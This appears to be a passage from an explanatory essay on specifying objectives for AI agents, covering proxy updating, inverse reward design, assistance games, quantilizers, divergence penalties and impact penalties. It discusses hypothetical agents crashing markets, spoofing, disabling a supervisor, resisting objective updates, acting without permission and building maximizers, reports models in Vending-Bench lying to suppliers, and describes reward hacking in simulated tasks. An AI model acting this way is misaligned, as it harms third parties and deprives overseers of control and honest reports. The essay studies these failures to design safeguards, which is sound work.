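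Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But in their formula, the number of bits per outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to write down. If one outcome in 2,700 is safe, a few bits can pick out a safe one even if its full description fills a terabyte. The terabyte figure makes sense only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, which might be true if every meaningless string of sensor readings counts as a possible outcome.

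### Outcomes that resemble each other

If outcomes are detailed enough, their attainability must be low. Suppose the record of the energy grid includes the results of 48 fair coin tosses. Even the best agent then has at most a 1 in 2⁴⁸ chance (about 1 in 280 trillion) of producing any particular record, so the bound already exceeds the size of the ten trillion words.

But nobody cares how the coins land. The bound is so high because Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, knowing that one record of tosses is good gives no information about a record that differs by a single toss.

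Marklund and colleagues call this assumption a limitation, and their Theorem 2 relaxes it by dividing outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The formula stays the same except that p is now the attainability of a cluster, meaning the best chance of ending up anywhere in it. If records that differ only in the coin tosses share a cluster, the tosses no longer affect the bound. If the agent could be sure of reaching some particular cluster, the bound would be only 2.3 bits.

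They still doubt that generalization solves the problem. In a deterministic environment, each outcome is either attainable or not. If the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound is as high as before. They describe this assumption as an extreme form of the natural expectation that similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

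The coins are a counterexample to the assumption. In a deterministic environment the tosses can come out only one way, so the agent can reach at most one of the 2⁴⁸ versions of a record, yet it may be able to reach the cluster every time. The assumption is more plausible for differences that the agent controls, such as where it sets the safety thresholds.

The bound therefore becomes prohibitive only if every cluster is very unlikely to be attainable, and the theorems don't establish whether this is true of human values. The theorems also assume that what people want is independent of what the environment makes possible. This is doubtful, because people's desires developed in this world and many are for things it can supply.

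### What language models already know

If values generalize well, a system that has learned from a great deal of human writing might fill in much of the missing detail itself. Matthew Barnett (2023) made a similar case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers had expected.

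His argument depends on distinguishing three things a system might do: understand human values without revealing what it knows, give operators a function they can query about how good any outcome is, and care about making that function's value high. His claim is about the second, which he calls solving the value identification problem. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions, so he expected operators would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

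Barnett contrasts this with Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", in which someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be farther from its centre. The wish leaves out her life and her health. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but that this doesn't make the message small. Barnett takes the essay to mean that it is hard to extract ordinary human judgements, which GPT-4 could already do fairly well. Looking back a year later, he put more weight on behaviour, writing that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them and rarely interpret them as literally as the old thought experiments imagined.

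MIRI's researchers replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values and had thought the hard part was getting it to act on them. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise, but that they had also described the values as hard to specify. He cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective function "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about".

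Soares also objected that the hard part of specifying values is singling out something that stays good when a very powerful system optimizes for it, and that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does isn't enough for that. Barnett asked what people could do to achieve this that future models couldn't. Soares said that ordinary people can't single out such a target directly either, but he thought careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing a system towards whatever people would want and leaving it to work out the details.

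A model that judges plans can be accurate enough for ordinary use and still fail under strong optimization. Suppose it recognizes every excellent plan but also rates one in 1,000 bad plans as excellent. Someone who asks it about a single bad plan will almost always get the right answer. But if an agent searches a million plans, of which ten are excellent, the model will rate those ten as excellent along with about 1,000 bad ones. A plan picked at random from that group has only about a 1% chance of being excellent.

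Barnett seems right that operators no longer have to list every common-sense constraint when they give a language model an ordinary instruction. But models in the Vending-Bench simulations lied to suppliers, though they would presumably have condemned such lies if asked. A model that judges outcomes well does little to help operators until they connect its judgments to what the system does. If they make those judgments the objective of a strong optimizer, they also have to deal with Soares's objection.

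### Updating the objective

Designers may not need to get the whole objective right in advance if they can revise it later. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems for a proxy that the designer specifies once. They suggest that the designer could give feedback while watching the agent, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

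Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy can raise true utility under certain conditions. In their model, the human looks at the world at regular intervals and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. These checks aren't enough by themselves, because between two of them the robot might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise the ones in the proxy.

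Under their Theorem 3, the human should build the proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities, or utility per unit of the scarce resource. As long as the world stays close enough to its current state, anything an efficient robot does to raise this proxy also raises true utility. The human can then choose a new proxy and repeat the process.

In the earlier content recommender example, revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s), so it is 1/2 for the first two and 1/14 for the others. Optimizing a proxy made of revenue and engagement therefore raises true utility at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and true utility is at its maximum of 20, so the operators should switch the system off. If the system finishes optimizing before anyone checks, true utility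 ends up below where it started. The operators therefore have to check more often if the system changes the world faster.

A further result is that the human can reach the best possible state by updating the proxy in rounds, provided the robot holds every omitted attribute at its current level. In each round, the human puts only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy. For the recommender, the first round could use revenue and diversity. The system would move both to 5, raising true utility from 16 to 18. A second round with engagement and well-being would raise it to 20. The operators reach this maximum even though each proxy omits two of their four concerns and the system can optimize it fully. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it would be hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

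These results also require that true utility have no increasing returns to any attribute and that the human be able to rank the sensitivities of all the attributes, including the ones the current proxy omits. Updates can therefore help operators who know about the fish in the river but can't fit every concern into one function, though not operators who never notice the fish.

The robot must also accept the updates, and a maximizer might resist them for the same reason that it might resist being switched off.

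### Treating the stated objective as evidence

An agent might accept corrections more readily if it treated its stated objective as evidence of what its operators want. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and three colleagues proposed one such method, inverse reward design. It assumes that a designer picks a reward function to make the robot behave well in the particular training environments the designer imagines. The robot then infers which true rewards would have led the designer to pick that function.

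Let w̃ be the weights in the stated reward and w a candidate for the true ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃ | w)

where P(w̃ | w) is higher the more true reward, according to w, the robot would earn in the training environments by following w̃.

The standard example is a robot that drives to a target across grass and dirt. The designer never thought of lava, and the training maps had none, but the robot later encounters some. Suppose the reward is 10 for reaching the target and -1 for each square of dirt. A direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. If the robot takes the stated reward literally, lava carries no penalty, so the direct route scores 7 and the detour scores 2.

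With inverse reward design, the robot treats the training maps as uninformative about lava. Suppose it initially considers a square of lava equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20. Seeing the designer's choice doesn't change these probabilities, because all three values explain that choice equally well. The direct route is then worth −13, 7 or 27, and the detour is worth 2 in every case.

However, the direct route still has the higher average, 7 against 2, so an expected utility maximizer would drive through the lava. Because uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues also made it risk-averse. A robot that compares the worst cases, −13 and 2, takes the detour. But it would also drive around a harmless patch of moss if it had never seen moss before, and it might hardly move in an unfamiliar place.

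Inverse reward design works best for concerns that never came up in training. If a concern did come up and the designer overlooked it, the robot may draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a farmer tests a pump controller on a river full of fish, doesn't notice them dying, and approves a reward that ignores them. A controller using this method would take the approval as evidence that the farmer doesn't care much about fish.

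### Asking before acting

In an assistance game, the agent can keep learning what people want while it works. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and learns from what the human does. It has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections, because they help it increase the shared reward.

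Suppose the trading agent assigns a 99% probability to its operators caring only about profit and a 1% probability to their also caring about other people's losses. Safe trading is worth $1 million in either case. Heavy trading is worth $3 million in the first case and −$97 million in the second.

| What the agent does | Expected value, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Trades safely | 1 |
| Trades heavily without asking | 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 97 = 2 |
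| Asks, then does what the operators prefer | 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 |

Asking is the best choice even though the agent is almost sure of the answer. Unlike the lava robot, this agent doesn't need to be risk-averse, because it can get the information before it acts. If the operators switched it off, it could treat that as information too.

The agent's willingness to ask permission depends on how reliable the operators' answers are. If operators who care only about profit would mistakenly refuse heavy trading half the time, asking would be worth $1.99 million, and the agent would do slightly better by trading heavily without permission. It would also stop asking once it was certain what the operators wanted, since their answer could no longer change its decision, and this would do no harm if it was right about what they wanted.

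The agent may misunderstand its operators' objections if the designers left a concern out of every possibility it considers. Suppose the agent assumes that its operators care only about the size of their own profits and losses, and is unsure how much they dislike risk. When they object to its plan to cause a crash, it can only conclude that they are afraid of losing money. It will then look for a way to cause the crash with less risk to their account.

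## Choosing good actions without maximizing

Operators can't add a concern to a utility function if none of them has noticed it. But they can build an agent that doesn't maximize its proxy utility, in the hope that milder optimization will do less damage to whatever the function omits. Finding a rule that reliably makes optimization milder is harder than it sounds.

### Why "good enough" fails

The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for accepting any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Suppose the trading agent accepts any strategy with an expected profit of at least $2 million. Heavy trading (B) earns $3 million and betting on a crash (C) earns $17.5 million, so the threshold allows both. If the agent happens to consider C first, it will try to crash the market. If it considers ordinary strategies first, it will stop at B, but only the search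 order keeps it from choosing C.

Operators could instead cap the agent's utility at $2 million and let it maximize the capped utility. This rules out C, because a 50% chance of losing $5 million outweighs a 50% chance of a gain that counts as only $2 million. But like the machine that must make exactly 15 widgets, the agent still has a reason to make success as certain as it can, for example by disabling a supervisor who could interrupt its trades.

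A satisficer may also reach its threshold by building a maximizer. A program that maximizes profit would meet the $2 million target, and might be easier to write than a trading strategy. Once running, the program would not stop at $2 million, and the satisficer would have no reason to make it stop.

A satisficer can even have a reason to become a maximizer. Suppose its threshold is an expected profit of $3 million, and it is about to enter a market that is equally likely to offer only a $1 million strategy or a choice between a $3 million strategy and a $5 million one. If the agent expects to settle for $3 million when given the choice, its expected profit is $2 million, below the threshold. If it rewrites itself as a maximizer, it will choose the $5 million strategy when available, raising its expected profit to $3 million. It could instead resolve to take the $5 million without rewriting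 itself, but then it would already be acting like a maximizer.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's quantilizer replaces the threshold with a random choice among actions that a trusted source might have taken. It works in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability γ(a). For a trading agent, this could be the chance that a human trader would choose a.
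2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a combined base probability of q, and discards the rest.
4. It picks at random from the actions it has kept, in proportion to their base probabilities.

An action above the cutoff therefore gets a probability of γ(a)/q, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. Actions that tie at the cutoff can share this remainder in proportion to their base probabilities, as in Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates its source. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions the source might take.

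The table shows a 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the top 10%. The figures for how often human traders use each strategy are invented. Careful stock-picking is a new strategy with no risk of a crash.

| Strategy | Expected profit, in millions of dollars | Human traders | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a crash and try to cause it (C) | 17.5 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Pick stocks carefully | 4 | 4% | 40% |
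| Trade heavily (B) | 3 | 10% | 59.999% |
| Trade safely (A) | 1 | 85.9999% | 0% |

A maximizer would always choose C, while the quantilizer chooses it one time in 100,000. The quantilizer's expected profit is $3.4 million, compared with $1.3 million for the human traders.

### The guarantee

Let P(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. No action gets more than γ(a)/q, so

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

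Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does to things the utility function omits, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected harm. The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected harm from drawing an action from the base distribution. The proof assumes only that c is non-negative, so the operators don't need to know what they left out.

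Suppose one base action in a million causes a market crash and the others never do. A 0.01-quantilizer multiplies that chance by at most 100, so each of its choices has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash. Over 250 trading days, with one independent choice a day, the chance of at least one crash is at most 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 2.5%. For the human traders it would be about 0.025%.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any rule with this protection. Suppose an agent must keep its expected harm to at most 1/q times the base level for every cost function. For any action a, one of these cost functions puts all the harm on a, so P(a) can't exceed γ(a)/q. To get the most expected utility within these limits, the agent should give the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is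 what a quantilizer does.

### Why a random choice can be safer

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues explain the benefit of randomness in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 that is accurate except in a few corrupt states. Randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random, but an agent that searches for high observed reward is drawn to the states where the observed reward is too high.

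Suppose a robot can stay in any of 1,000 states, and one of them shows a reward of 1 but is really worth 0. A robot that maximizes observed reward could settle in this corrupt state and earn nothing. If the observed rewards are spread evenly enough, at least 32 states will show 0.968 or more. A robot that picks one of these at random has at most a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the corrupt state, so its average true reward is at least about 0.94.

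Whether random choice helps depends on what the agent randomizes over. If 99 of a robot's 100 actions lead to a corrupt state, choosing an action at random will almost always take it there, and Everitt and colleagues show that two common ways of adding randomness in reinforcement learning fail for this reason. A trader who chooses uniformly among 1,000 ways to spoof the market and one equally profitable honest strategy will nearly always spoof. A base distribution taken from human traders avoids this if they seldom spoof. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the retargetable procedures in their work on power-seeking, so randomness alone doesn't rule out power-seeking either.

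### Ordinary steps, extraordinary sequences

The 2.5% figure assumes that each day's risk depends only on that day's action. The guarantee can fail when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose human traders buy a share at random on half of all days. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks buying above selling and makes a fresh choice each day will buy every day. Each purchase is only twice as likely as it was with the human traders, but the probability of 26 purchases in a row rises from 1 in 67 million to 1. In Zhou, Chen and Wei's simulated market, manipulation began with about 26 days of buying.

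Taylor gives an example with two games, in each of which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that much utility. The base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that treats each game separately picks a number between 0.875 and 1 both times. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/64. If all the harm comes from these pairs, the quantilizer multiplies the expected harm by 64.

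If the agent instead quantilizes over pairs, it picks from the top eighth of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. Only one in eight of these falls in the harmful region, so the expected harm grows by a factor of 8, in line with the guarantee. But the agent's average utility is 1.67, compared with 1.875 when it treats the games separately.

A trader could likewise choose a whole year's policy at once. That would restore the guarantee, but the operators would need a base distribution over year-long policies. A typical policy in the top 1% might also improve on human trading only slightly each day.

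### Risky habits and imperfect models of people

The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution, so it gives little protection if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous. In the trading table, human traders choose heavy trading 10% of the time, which gives them about a 0.1% chance of causing a crash. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses it six times as often, and its chance of causing a crash rises to 0.6%.

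Changing q has an irregular effect:

| q | Chance of choosing C | Expected profit, in millions of dollars | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.0001% | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 3.4 | 0.6% |
| 0.04 | 0.0025% | 4.0 | 0.001% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 17.5 | 50% |

At q = 0.04, the agent picks stocks carefully almost every time, which is more profitable and safer than what the human traders do. Operators would stop there if they could see the last column, but if they saw only the profit column they would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* warns of this temptation, because lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly all at once.

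Ordinary actions can also have large effects that happen to cancel out. Suppose human decisions cause an average of $100 million of hidden harm and $101 million of hidden benefit. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise the average harm to as much as $10 billion, while the benefits might not grow with it and could even disappear.

If the base distribution came from a model that predicted one trader perfectly, it would put all the probability on a single action, and the quantilizer would have nothing to choose from. A less accurate model gives the quantilizer more options, but includes some by mistake. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to something no trader would do, a 0.01-quantilizer may do it 1% of the time.

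A quantilizer might also build a maximizer. MIRI points out that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize, and that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. But according to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. How serious this risk is depends on the job. Human traders seldom build powerful new agents, but AI engineers routinely build optimizers, so a base distribution drawn from engineers would offer much weaker protection.

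### When quantilizing beats imitating or maximizing

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared the guarantees of quantilizing, imitating and maximizing. He split true utility into the explicit reward the agent receives and an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. The agent also gets human demonstrations, whose average implicit reward Carey assumed to be at least −k. Under this assumption, a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must mostly respect it in the demonstrations.

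The best method depends on how good or bad the implicit part can be. If it can only subtract value, possibly without limit, quantilizing has the best guarantee, which is its expected explicit reward minus k/q. If hidden harm averaged only $0.1 million in the human trading data, imitation would guarantee an average of $1.2 million, a 0.1-quantilizer $2.4 million, and a 0.01-quantilizer −$6 million. Stronger selection raises the guarantee at first, but lowers it once k/q grows faster than the expected explicit reward.

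If hidden losses have a known limit, at least one of maximizing and imitating has a better guarantee than quantilizing. For example, if those losses are at most $5 million, a maximizer that earns $17.5 million is sure to be worth at least $12.5 million. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee, because the demonstrations might contain enormous hidden harms offset by enormous hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while dropping the benefits.

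Carey's result is also evidence against some obvious compromises, such as scoring each action on a combination of reward and similarity to the demonstrations, then taking the action with the best total. An agent that did this would always take the same action, which people might almost never choose, and Carey shows that the loss can be unlimited.

He tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward:

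| Task | What the designer wanted | What the agent was rewarded for | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Stay up and move forward | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score without trapping the ball | The game's score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

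The quantilizers learned by imitating only the demonstrations with the highest explicit reward. Carey had 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. In all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than an agent trained to maximize the explicit reward. But imitating all the demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Quantilizing clearly beat this only in Hopper, with q = 0.01.

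Most of the protection in these experiments therefore seems to have come from copying people, with selection helping in one of the three tasks. The results also don't match the theory, since Video Pinball was the only task where quantilizing had a guarantee. Carey notes that his quantilizers saw only samples from the base distribution and learned to imitate them imperfectly.

### Best-of-n sampling and penalties for drifting

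Developers of language models already use best-of-n sampling, which is close to a quantilizer. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n that the model generates, so this method makes it at most n times as likely as before. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a 0.01-quantilizer, but it is slightly less efficient. On average, its answers beat 99.0% of the model's ordinary answers, while a random pick from the top 1% beats 99.5%.

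The ceiling offers little protection when n is large. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers in their experiments, which could make an answer 60,000 times as likely as before. In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward model can get worse as n grows, and proposed an alternative that doesn't.

The KL penalty that developers usually add in reinforcement learning gives a different kind of protection. For each answer, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A quantilizer limits the largest ratio, whereas KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio. Logarithms grow slowly, so a KL penalty can tolerate an enormous ratio for a single answer. According to a formula that Marklund and colleagues derive, the agent that best balances reward against the penalty gives each option a probability proportional to

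γ(a) × exp(λ × r(a))

where r is the proxy reward and λ is the optimization pressure. With λ = 1, an answer that scores 14 points more than all the others becomes about 1.2 million times as likely relative to them. If it was a one-in-a-million answer, the model now gives it more than half the time.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends chi-squared divergence instead. This is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1, so large ratios count for much more. The table shows how likely an action with a base probability of one in a million can become if each measure is capped at its value for a 0.01-quantilizer.

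| What the operators limit | Highest possible chance of the action |
|---|---|
| The largest ratio (quantilizer) | 0.01% |
| The average ratio (chi-squared divergence) | 1% |
| The average logarithm of the ratio (KL divergence) | 38% |

The chi-squared guarantee depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward under a reference policy, such as current practice. Let r be the correlation between them, which must be positive, and χ² the divergence from that policy. Measuring gains in standard deviations under the reference policy,

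gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by 0.8, true reward rises by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. If the proxy rises by less than 0.6, true reward is not guaranteed to rise.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the agent with the reference policy by how often it ends up in each state and what it does there, rather than by its individual choices alone. This helps with the trader who buys for 26 days, because each purchase looks normal but human traders would almost never hold so many shares. On reward-hacking tasks from Pan and colleagues' work, this method led to better true reward in every environment than comparing choices alone. Chi-squared divergence often beat KL divergence, and its results depended less on the exact size of the penalty.

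### Goldilocks' Law

Each of these methods needs a setting, such as q, n or the size of a penalty. Marklund and colleagues, whose earlier theorems concern how much information a safe objective needs, prove a result about this setting called Goldilocks' Law. They show that even a tiny amount of information can be useful if the agent optimizes weakly enough.

One approach starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, chooses among them at random, and penalizes the agent's KL divergence from this random choice. If some of these policies are actually better than others, then for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a pressure λ > 0 at which the agent does better than the random choice.

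In the proof, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. Good policies then score slightly higher on average, so as λ begins to rise from zero, probability shifts towards them and true reward rises.

But the theorem only establishes that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It doesn't give the value of λ, the size of the improvement, or how far past the best value operators can go before things get worse. The proof also uses a favorable proxy, whose errors are independent of the true reward, whereas leaving out a concern can produce errors that are biased in one direction. In the trading example, even slight pressure towards profit does harm because it mainly moves the agent from safe trading to heavy trading.

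Marklund and colleagues write that, in practice, developers limit optimization pressure by keeping a model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early. These methods may be nearly equivalent, since Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty affected the true score about as much as stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues could use a "gold" reward model to decide when to stop. Operators without one would have to pay for careful human evaluations during training, and those evaluations would have to cover the concern that the proxy omits.

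### Penalizing impact

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep an agent close to familiar behaviour. An impact penalty instead discourages the agent from changing the world more than it needs to, even in ways nobody listed.

In one of the environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent has to reach a goal, but a box blocks the way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, and since the agent can't pull, the box stays there for good. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can push it back. The reward depends only on how quickly the agent reaches the goal, so a maximizer takes the quickest route and traps the box.

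In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It measures how many states the agent could have reached from a baseline, such as the situation that would exist if it had done nothing, but can no longer reach. Suppose trapping the box puts 60% of the states out of reach and saves two steps, each worth 1 point. If the penalty for losing every state is 10 points, trapping the box loses 6 points and gains 2, so the agent takes the longer route even though its utility function doesn't mention the box. If the penalty for losing every state were only 3 points, trapping the box would lose 1.8 points and the agent would still do it.

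Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed soon afterwards, is based on goals instead of states. The designers choose some auxiliary reward functions, possibly at random, and penalize each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to earn reward under them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gathering power or resources that its task doesn't need.

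Both methods depend on the baseline, and each obvious choice has a drawback. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, dishes of sushi travel along a conveyor belt towards a diner, and an agent that tries to preserve the starting state may stop the diner from eating.

If an agent is penalized for changing the world from how it would have been had the agent never acted, it may undo its own good work. Suppose operators reward the agent for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt. After collecting the reward, the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

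Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this problem, but it can remove the incentive to prevent delayed harm. Suppose the agent opens a door, and wind coming through it will soon knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leaves it open, so the baseline already includes the broken vase. The agent then has no reason to close the door, unless the penalty covered effects far enough into the future when the agent opened it.

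An impact penalty would also protect the market only indirectly. A penalty based on reachable states may not deter the trading agent from causing a crash that ruins other investors, since the agent may still be able to reach as many states as before. Attainable utility preservation might deter it because gaining $40 million would greatly increase what it could do, but earning the same amount honestly would be penalized about as much.

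### What each method gives up

The limit on how often a quantilizer does something terrible also applies to brilliant actions. If human researchers would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10 million. Best-of-100 has the same limit and takes about 100 times as much computation as generating one answer. Both methods suit tasks where a good human performance, or a little better, is enough.

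KL and chi-squared penalties let an agent take a rare action more often if its reward is high enough. This makes them more useful for finding new solutions, but it also lets the agent take rare harmful actions more often.

An impact penalty doesn't require the agent to act like a person, so it can allow an unusual method that changes little. It is poorly suited to tasks whose purpose is a large change, such as ending a disease. In simpler tasks, the agent can still perform well under the penalty. In 2020, Turner and two colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in large simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and reported that the agent avoided many side effects with a modest loss of performance.

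Taylor has suggested that quantilizers could lose less performance if they were required to have low impact only in a restricted domain. A trading agent might then search hard for patterns in company accounts but stay close to human behaviour when it places orders. This would help if the operators could tell which activities need the restriction, though they could still profit from market manipulation by loosening it. If a rival's maximizer earned $17.5 million while their quantilizer earned $3.4 million, they might well be tempted to lower q.
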